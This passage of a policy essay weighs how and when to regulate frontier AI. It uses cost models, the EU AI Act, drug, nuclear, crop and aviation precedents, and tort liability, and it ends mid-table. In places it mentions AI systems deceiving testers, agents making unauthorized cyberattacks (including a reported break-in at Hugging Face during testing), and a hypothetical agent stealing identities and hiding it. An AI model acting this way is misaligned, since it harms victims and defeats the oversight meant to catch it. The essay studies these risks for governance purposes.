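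By these criteria, the dilemma should be weaker for cyberattacks than for AI systems that escape their developers' control. Security engineers have studied computer worms for decades, so they know many of the defences even if the attacker is new. They have much less experience with systems that deceive their testers.

### The pacing problem

The Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge and entrenchment, while the pacing problem concerns speed. Larry Downes gave a popular statement of the pacing problem in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing that technology changes exponentially but social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In 2011, law professor Gary Marchant described a "growing gap" between emerging technologies and the law. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, from the Washington think tank AEI, adds that technologies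 now go from development to retirement in years instead of the decades they once took.

A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know what to write. Congress had the opposite problem with fake intimate images made by AI. They were circulating by 2017, and nobody needed research to see the harm, but Congress did not pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act until 2025. Faster procedures would have helped in that case, but a legislature that does not yet understand the danger needs research and incident reports.

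Karanai Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that regulators often deliberately wait for a technology to mature, so that they do not waste effort on one that fails or write a bad rule for one that is still changing. He doubts that this works for AI, which spreads quickly and may have changed again before a rule takes effect.

Companies can also exploit the delay. Karanai Margan describes firms that grow as fast as possible where the law is unclear or unfavourable, until they have too many users to ban, and then lobby for rules that suit them. Uber did this under its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Because companies can entrench themselves deliberately, waiting to regulate has greater drawbacks than it first appears.

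### Whether law should target technology at all

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney, objects to the image of a race between law and technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), she argues that it treats them as two objects whose progress can be measured and compared. Most inventions need no legal response. As she writes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, the electric can opener required no new law, and killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device.

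She considers "technology" a poor way to group legal problems, because the word covers tools, factories, applied science and much else. A lawyer preparing for rural practice would learn little by reading only cases about horses. Lawmakers should look instead at the new conduct that an invention makes possible, which can cause four kinds of legal problem:

- The conduct may need a special rule, as when railways endangered their workers and the towns they passed through.
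- Existing law may be unclear, as when lawyers asked whether data stored in a computer counted as writing.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little, because its drafters did not have the new conduct in mind.
- An existing rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

*Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) takes a similar approach to AI and recommends that policymakers examine how, when and why particular applications change society.

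This objection is stronger against broad AI laws than against frontier laws. An AI agent attacking a network without anyone's instructions is new conduct, and Bennett Moses's own list allows for special rules in such cases. But a frontier law that relies on a compute threshold still targets the technology, and the threshold can go out of date.

### Acting now or waiting to learn

Two positions dominate the debate over timing. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, a government should restrict a new technology until its developers show that it is safe. Permissionless innovation, the title of a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, is the view that people should be free to experiment by default and that governments should not legislate out of fear of hypothetical worst cases.

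Dickinson's position is close to Thierer's. He argues that ordinary injury, contract and criminal law can handle nearly all new technology, and that people have repeatedly panicked over harmless things such as novels, comic books and lifts. His examples are a useful warning against overreaction, but most of them concern media. Two of Parson's cases, smog and ozone depletion, show that people can also worry too little.

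A simple calculation shows when each position goes wrong. The example is invented. A government is considering safety certificates for a new kind of AI agent that manages bank accounts. It can require them now, or wait two years and find out whether the agents are harmful. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

- p is the chance that the agents are harmful, here 0.2.
- C is the cost of regulating, here 30.
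- d is the harm that customers suffer during the two years if the agents are harmful, here 10.
- L is the extra cost of acting late, here 20, because banks will have built the agents into their systems.

Acting now costs C, which is 30, whether or not the agents are harmful. Waiting costs nothing if they are harmless, but if they are harmful, society suffers d and then incurs both C and L. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p(d + C + L), or 0.2 × (10 + 30 + 20) = 12. This is less than 30, so the government should wait. If d is 200 instead of 10, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 250 = 50, and the government should act now. The two choices have the same expected cost when d is 100.

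The same formula gives a break-even probability. Acting now is cheaper whenever p is greater than C / (C + d + L).

| Harm while waiting (d) | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Acting now is cheaper if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 20% |
| 200 | 30 | 50 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 210 | 2.9% |

Collingridge's entrenchment corresponds to L. The pacing problem affects both d and L. A product that spreads quickly does more damage and becomes harder to change during the same two years, and a slow legislature lengthens the wait.

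Precaution is the wrong choice when harms are small and reversible. In the first row, a government that acts now spends 30 to avoid an expected cost of 12, and there is a four-in-five chance that the agents are harmless. Much of the early internet was probably like this, since a company could fix a faulty website in an afternoon.

Permissionless innovation fails when harms are large and come early, because the damage happens before anyone has learned from it. The catastrophic harms that frontier laws address are of this kind. When d is large, even a small chance of harm can justify a cheap rule, but not necessarily an expensive one. If certificates cost 300 rather than 30 and d is 200, acting now would make sense only if the chance of harm exceeded 58%. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for a duty to publish a safety plan than for a licensing system that delays every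 new model.

### What the calculation leaves out

People disagree about p, and the formula gives no way to tell who is right. Suppose one official puts the chance of harm at 3% and another at 0.4%, roughly the gap between the median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters in the extinction tournament. If d is 1,000, the first official calculates an expected loss of 31.5 from waiting and wants to act, while the second calculates 4.2 and wants to wait.

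The government may also learn nothing by waiting. If it knows no more after two years and regulates anyway, the expected cost is pd + C + L, which is 52 when d is 10. Waiting then beats acting now only if the chance of learning the answer is above 55%. That chance may be low for rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is 2% each year, two years will pass without one 96% of the time, so two years without an accident are very weak evidence of safety.

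Regulators usually have options between a full rule and nothing. Suppose d is 200, but a duty to report incidents, which costs 4, would alert officials early enough to hold d down to 50. Waiting with that duty in place costs 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 24, less than acting now (30) or simply waiting (50). *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules designed for regular revision as the default for new technologies, with separate planning for extreme outcomes.

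Others disagree about how strict such rules should be. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that governments should regulate technologies that are still taking shape "differently and probably less". Parson argues that when waiting could bring serious harm, governments should err toward too much control at first and keep the power to loosen it. One of his examples is the sale of gene-editing kits to hobbyists for about $200, because nobody could supervise thousands of home laboratories once the kits were sold. He concedes that his approach would move some power from elected legislators to technical experts.

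The calculation also assumes that an early rule works, but a rule can easily miss the harm when regulators are guessing what the technology will become. Suppose the rule has an even chance of missing, in which case the government later has to pay for a second one. If d is 200, acting now costs 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 and waiting costs 50, so waiting is again the better choice.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act tied most duties to a system's intended purpose. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so it did not clearly fit any of these categories.

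The speed of technology is only part of the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, in 2020, so the technology existed when the Commission published its draft, but few officials could yet see how much it would matter. This is closer to Collingridge's problem than to Downes's.

The draft let the Commission correct mistakes by adding new uses to the high-risk list without fresh legislation, but only within eight areas that the draft already named, such as education and employment. This made it easy to add the kinds of uses the drafters expected, but it was little help with a model that people could use in all eight areas and many others.

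Legislators therefore had to add provisions while the bill was in progress. National governments included general-purpose systems in the version they agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but left most of the detail for later. The European Parliament added its own duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 gave every provider of a general-purpose model some documentation duties, with exceptions for open models. It also added testing, security and incident-reporting duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act came into force in August 2024.

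Someone who favours waiting can point out that if the EU had moved faster, it would have passed a law without provisions for the models that now worry legislators most. The long procedure gave legislators time to learn, and no general-purpose model is known to have caused a catastrophe in the meantime, though legislators could not have been sure of that in 2021. Someone who favours acting early can reply that legislators had a bill to amend when ChatGPT appeared only because the Commission had started early. The Act took forty months from proposal to entry into force, so at the same speed a bill first proposed in December 2022 would have come into force in April 2026.

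The Act's definition of AI changed too. The Commission had listed the techniques that counted as AI, including ordinary statistical methods, so the law could have covered software that few people would call AI. The list was over-inclusive in the sense Bennett Moses describes, and the final text dropped it. The Commission can now adjust the compute threshold and other criteria for systemic risk on its own, but changing the main duties still requires agreement between the Parliament and national governments.

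## What regulation did to drugs, nuclear power, crops and aviation

Researchers have spent decades trying to measure how safety rules affected older technologies. Defenders of regulation usually cite airlines, while critics cite medicines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where strict approval requirements coincided with fewer products or higher costs. All the estimates are open to dispute because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules.

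### Drugs

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that new drugs were safe, but generally not that they worked. Applications took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because Merrell had too little clinical evidence. By autumn 1961 officials abroad had linked the drug to severe limb deformities in newborns, and thousands of cases eventually came to light. The FDA found 17 in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

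Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove efficacy in controlled trials, put human testing under closer FDA supervision and ended automatic approval. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), argue that these rules would not have stopped thalidomide. They may be right about the efficacy requirement, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. But the drug reached American patients through loosely supervised testing, and the amendments tightened that supervision.

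Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, produced the best-known estimate of how much the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs. He built a model that predicted this number from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available, and fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted about 41 drugs a year with a new active ingredient after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

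Losing 25 drugs a year would do little harm if they were all useless, so Peltzman checked whether experts thought better of the drugs that came later. From the American Medical Association's reviews, he classed 8 of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, against 2 of 94 introduced in 1964–70. The samples were too small to settle the matter. The committees that chose drugs for public assistance patients in Illinois and California were no more likely to list the newer ones. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law. His estimates for 1970 were:

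| Effect on consumers | Annual value |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost from drugs never introduced | $300–400 million cost |
| Weaker price competition | About $50 million cost |
| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | $100–150 million saving at most, and under half that if buyers learn from experience |
| Net effect | Cost equal to a 5–10% tax on $5 billion of drug purchases |

Other things changed in the 1960s too. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries, thalidomide made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and advances in toxicology made testing more expensive. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate the effects of these changes from those of the law by comparing the United States with Britain, which began safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number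 of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the amendments, they roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. The paper's regressions suggest that the amendments multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise. This estimate is cautious because British firms also sold drugs in America, so American rules probably caused some of their decline.

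Peltzman may also have undercounted the benefits. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged about a third of them ineffective. This result is not directly comparable with Peltzman's, because he counted only drugs with new active ingredients and the FDA also reviewed other products, but patients paid for those products too. Peltzman also left safety out of his analysis. He called the analysis "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", but reported that a separate study of such drugs made the law look worse.

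Congress later reduced the delays while still requiring proof of efficacy. From 1992 drug companies paid fees to support the FDA's reviews, and the agency had to meet performance goals. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) cites research that found large gains for consumers with minimal loss of safety. But after Congress introduced similar fees for generic drugs in 2012, their median approval time rose from 32 months to 42. From 2017 the FDA had a commissioner who made competition a priority, and a new law required the agency to prioritize drugs with few manufacturers. Generic approvals increased by about a third.

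### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had no single rule comparable to the efficacy requirement for drugs. During the 1970s American regulators set increasingly detailed standards for steps such as placing concrete and testing steel bars, and began stationing inspectors at construction sites. They demanded still more documentation after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total installed capacity. For three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was cheaper than any later one.

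Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs. A 1988 government cost database attributed some of this to new safety rules, along with designs that changed during construction, rushed engineering and low morale. These causes are hard to separate because a new safety standard could force engineers to redesign a part that workers had already installed, but better planning might have let them make the change before installation.

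Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed about 30% of the rise to safety staff interfering with work on site. The result may not hold for whole plants, because direct spending on the containment was only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. Safety rules may also account for more than 30% of the rise, since some of the design changes that they counted separately had safety goals too. Poor management also raised costs. In one survey of six plants, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

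Other countries' records suggest that costs did not have to rise so much. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles cost figures for 349 reactors in seven countries. A Breakthrough Institute piece of the same title describes the result as very different from the familiar American and French story. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a newsletter he calls a work in progress, concludes that the American increase "reflected policy choice".

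Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the seven-country study uses overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and incurred no interest. If a utility borrows at 8% and spends evenly, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 53% to one that takes ten. A comparison of overnight costs therefore leaves out the interest that builds up when rules delay construction, which is one of the main ways that regulation makes a plant expensive. Safety rules were clearly a substantial cause of the increase in American costs, but none of these studies shows that they caused most of it.

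### Genetically modified crops

The United States and the European Union took opposite approaches to regulating genetically engineered crops. In 1986 the US government decided that existing laws were enough, and that agencies should judge the product, not the method used to make it. A seed company consults the FDA voluntarily about food safety, though it may need clearance from the Agriculture Department before planting and from the Environmental Protection Agency if the plant produces an insecticide. EU law has applied to these crops since 1990 because of how they are made. The European Food Safety Authority assesses each crop, and national governments then vote on it. They often fail to reach the required majority for or against, which leaves the decision to the European Commission.

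The EU's approval procedure for genetically modified crops can last more than a decade. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize in Europe, and in 2014 EU governments were still arguing over it, with 19 of the 28 opposed. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

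ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, counted about 71 million hectares of genetically modified crops in the United States in 2019 and about 112,000 in the EU, nearly all of them in Spain. Research in the EU declined. The Commission's research centre reported in 2003 that field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

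The law was only part of the reason. European supermarkets began removing genetically modified ingredients in the late 1990s because customers did not want them, and faster approvals might not have created a market. The one modified maize that EU farmers grow resists an insect that is a serious pest in Spain but much less so in northern Europe.

It is also unclear how much Europe lost. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that modified crops raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. The US National Academies (2016) found no sign in national data that modified crops had sped up the growth of American yields, and no evidence that foods made from them were riskier to eat than conventional ones. European consumers therefore seem to have gained little safety from the long delays, even if European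 farmers lost less than the worldwide averages suggest.

### Aviation

Air travel is among the most heavily regulated activities in the world, and it has become very safe. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, certifies aircraft designs, airlines, pilots and mechanics, and most other countries have similar systems. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell roughly fortyfold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

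Flying also became safer for reasons other than regulation. Jet engines became more reliable, simulators improved pilot training, and airlines had a commercial reason to avoid crashes, which frighten customers away. But Barnett found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times that in the safest. The same models of aircraft fly everywhere, so differences in equipment alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Oversight, training and airports probably all contribute, though no study has cleanly separated their effects.

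Deregulation can remove rules that protect established firms without removing those that protect passengers. In 1978 Congress ended federal control over U.S. airlines' fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Competition increased and the accident rate continued to fall.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the system can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, relying on one sensor at a time. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the agency's own engineers never fully assessed the stronger version. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

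Investigators disagreed about whether delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended the practice in January 2020 as an effective use of expertise. Later that year, the House transportation committee concluded that delegation had given Boeing too much influence over its own oversight. The FAA also made a serious mistake of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

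### Unseen costs and unseen benefits

In most of these disputes, one group of victims is much easier to see than another. Legislators could meet children whom thalidomide had injured, but no one knows which patients died because a company never developed a drug. Officials may have to explain to Congress why they approved a dangerous drug, but they seldom hear complaints about delaying a good one. If the good drug would have saved 5,000 lives a year, a two-year delay results in 10,000 deaths.

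Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* discusses Hooper and Henderson's claim that the 1962 amendments were a worse tragedy than the drug because they led to "six decades of lost lives". Peltzman's figures cannot prove this, since he measured consumers' lost benefits in dollars, not deaths. But the reasoning is sound, and it applies beyond medicine. When a utility burns coal because a reactor is too expensive, the people who die from the air pollution never come up in debates about reactor safety. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009.

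The same bias can also favour too little regulation. When a rule prevents a crash, the passengers don't learn that it saved them, but the manufacturer knows what the paperwork cost. A good safety record can therefore weaken support for the oversight that helped to produce it. For example, after years of very safe flying, Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. President Trump signed it on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The law did not cause that crash, because the FAA had certified the MAX the year before.

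People probably overestimate the value of rules just after a disaster and underestimate it after a long quiet period. The best way to correct for this is to compare places that chose differently. Kelsey's decision on thalidomide is famous because other countries sold the drug and Americans could see what they had escaped. Grabowski and colleagues could estimate the cost of the efficacy rule because Britain had not yet adopted one. Frontier AI offers fewer such comparisons because a handful of companies sell the same models in many countries.

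### Where safety regulation has worked

Regulation works best when officials can measure the harm they want to reduce. Airlines operate about 35 million flights a year worldwide. If the chance of a fatal accident rose from 1 in 5 million flights to 1 in a million, the expected number of fatal accidents would rise from 7 a year to 35, and regulators would notice within months. Europe's crop regulators had no comparable count. Nobody could identify injuries from modified food, so regulators couldn't use a fall in injuries to show that the rules were working, and a government that distrusted the crops could always ask for more evidence.

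Frontier AI has also caused no catastrophes, but a few years without one are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Developers can measure what their models can do and how often the models refuse dangerous requests, but nobody has established how these results translate into a probability of disaster.

Aviation regulators also learn from small failures. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, usually without penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A near miss often has the same causes as a collision, so engineers can fix a problem before it kills anyone. Some of frontier AI's dangers can be studied in the same way. AI agents have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and investigators can use the records of what they did to find which safeguards failed. But with biological weapons, there may be no small attacks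 to learn from before a large one. An AI system that deceives its testers could also have a clean record until it fails seriously.

Someone independent has to investigate those failures. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines crashes but does not write aviation rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticize the FAA without criticizing its own work. It has access to wreckage and flight recorders, and it publishes its findings. Frontier AI has no federal equivalent, and most of the evidence stays with the developer. Congress could change this without first agreeing on how safe a model must be.

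Regulators must be able to loosen rules as well as tighten them. The FDA shortened its reviews once it had more money and firm targets. The EU has found it much harder to loosen its rules on crops. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the strict 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, and the Commission did not propose an exemption for many of them until 2023. Whether regulators can loosen rules on frontier AI depends on how legislators write the statute. An agency that can raise a compute threshold, or drop a test that no longer finds anything, can correct an early mistake without waiting for a new law.

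Frontier AI, like aviation, has few manufacturers to watch, which makes oversight easier. The 737 MAX suggests how a regulator could waste that advantage. Developers know their models far better than officials do, so some delegation is probably unavoidable, but the regulator needs to hear about every major change and have enough engineers to question it. It also needs a way to stop a product after approval. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, far faster than airlines can ground a fleet, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

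## Liability and insurance

Tort liability does not require officials to understand a product before it goes on sale. Frontier developers already face it, because tort law covers almost every risky activity by default. But judges have made most of that law case by case, and they have decided very few cases about general-purpose AI.

### The four parts of a claim

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company whose researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines worldwide. If a hospital among the victims sued for negligence, it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damages, like any negligence plaintiff.

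Duty is the easiest part to establish. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, even those they have no contract with. The company therefore owes the hospital a duty.

To prove breach, the hospital must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. It might show that the researchers left the test machine connected to the internet, that the company broke a safety statute, or that the company ignored a precaution its competitors take. If the evidence conflicts, a jury decides.

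To prove causation, the hospital must show that its machines would have been safe if the company had taken care, and that the damage was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. The company's own records may settle both points. If a thief used the model to steal someone's bank password, however, the victim might never learn that AI was involved. Courts also tend to excuse a company when a criminal misused its product in a way it could not have foreseen. Frontier developers will find that defence difficult, because they have warned publicly about many kinds of misuse. But courts can interpret "foreseeable" broadly or narrowly, and some have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable crimes.

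Damages are money that compensates for a loss. Courts readily award damages for injuries and broken property, but often refuse them for purely financial losses such as a day's missed business. Courts can add punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

### Negligence and strict liability

Courts usually ask narrow questions about whether a defendant took reasonable care. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025), a law professor, gives the example of a road accident. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the model at all. A developer that followed the best current practice would then owe nothing, even if everyone knew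 that practice was inadequate.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping a tiger. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) later argued that frontier AI belongs in this category of abnormally dangerous activities. But courts seldom add to the category, and they usually decline to apply the rule once a product has left its maker's control. A model that escapes during testing therefore fits the category better than one that a customer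 misuses.

Legislators could extend strict liability themselves. Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped to design, deals with cases such as a user telling an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent stealing strangers' identities and hiding the theft. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution that would have prevented it. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Some torts require a state of mind, such as intent. For these, courts would have to infer the same state of mind from the agent's behaviour as they would from a person's, unless the developer disproves it.

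Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for dangers. Under negligence, an internal memo that describes a risk can become the best evidence against the company that wrote it, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that the company not investigate. Under strict liability, the memo matters much less because the company must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless.

The main drawback of strict liability is that it can discourage useful work. If a model helps millions of people who never pay for it, its developer bears the full cost of accidents but collects only part of the benefit. Weil would correct this by subsidizing valuable research, which is sensible in theory but depends on Congress choosing the right projects. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that the rule could also limit the development of open source AI.

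Product liability, a separate branch of tort law, combines strict and fault-based rules in a mix that varies by state. It applies only if a court considers the AI system a product. Courts have usually held that software is a product only when it is part of a physical object, but that may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The companies involved later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

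### What plaintiffs are claiming

Most injury claims against frontier developers allege that chatbots harmed their users. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. If a jury accepts that argument, the claim fails on causation.

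Another family sued on 27 October 2026 over the death of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her medication in about 25 days. Their claims include negligence and defective design, and no court had ruled on them when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI replied that the model was an older one it had since withdrawn. Withdrawing a model protects later users but is no defence to a claim about earlier harm.

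Legal claims that a user hurt someone else are closer to the misuse that frontier laws address. A man in North Carolina alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence, but a civil claimant only has to show that an allegation is more likely true than not. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University has also sued, alleging that the chatbot failed to recognize the threat in the accused gunman's messages.

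Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging mainly that it claimed its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. California has since sued over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hid information from the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected that description but called the incident a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

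Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A victim may have good commercial reasons to make such a deal, but a private deal sets no legal precedent.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States in applying strict liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software counts as a product even when a customer uses it online, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

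The directive also makes those things easier to prove. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume the product was defective if the company refuses, though the company can rebut that presumption. Victims can claim for corrupted personal data and, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes, for medically recognized psychological harm. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if a software update, or the lack of a necessary security update, caused it.

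These rules would do little for a company in Hugging Face's position. Only individuals, not businesses, can claim under the directive, and a model still in testing has probably not reached the market. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a customer whose AI agent loses money. Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity.

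National governments must write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into their own law, and some are late. Germany was well advanced by October and Spain had barely started, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot use the directive against a private company until national law changes.

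The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a replacement, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act is enough, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Italy already has a decree, in force since 30 September, that lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence, rely on a presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

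### When liability works better than regulation

Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, gave the standard account of this choice in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He named four factors:

- Knowledge: liability works better when companies understand the risks and the possible precautions better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precaution to them.
- Ability to pay: regulation works better when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, since a company cannot lose more than that.
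- Chance of escaping a lawsuit: regulation works better when victims are scattered, the harm takes years to appear or nobody can trace its source.
- Administrative cost: liability is often cheaper, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time.

Developers of frontier AI know their models much better than any agency does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. It is less clear that liability would cost less to administer, because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch and lawsuits are expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

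The other two factors, whether victims can sue the developer and whether it can pay, depend on the harm. A family that sues over a chatbot's advice usually has the conversation as evidence, and the developer can afford to pay. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may have no idea which model wrote it. After a catastrophe, the victims might know whom to sue but find the company bankrupt. Shavell concluded that many risks call for both liability and regulation, and most countries use both for cars, aircraft and medicines.

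### A company that cannot pay

A hypothetical example shows why ability to pay matters. A developer can spend $50 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm a year (0.1% × $100 billion), so society gains twice what it costs.

But the developer is worth only $20 billion, so an accident would bankrupt it and the victims would never collect the remaining $80 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only 0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million a year, so a company that cares only about money would not buy it.

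Negligence gives this company a stronger incentive than strict liability, but not enough to make it take the precaution. A court that understood the figures would call it careless to omit the precaution, since it costs less than the harm it prevents. A company that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the accident happened, so it would avoid its whole expected loss of 0.2% × $20 billion = $40 million, which is less than the precaution's $50 million cost. A company worth $30 billion would take the precaution under negligence, where it saves $60 million, but not under strict liability, where it saves $30 million. Negligence loses this advantage if the court has never heard of the precaution or the victims cannot prove that the company omitted it.

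Insurance can solve the problem if the law requires enough of it. Suppose the developer must carry $60 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly its expected payout. The premium is $120 million a year without the precaution and $60 million with it. The precaution costs $50 million and saves $60 million in premiums, so the developer now has a financial reason to take it.

| Loss that the company or its insurer would bear | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it justify $50 million? |
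|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | No |
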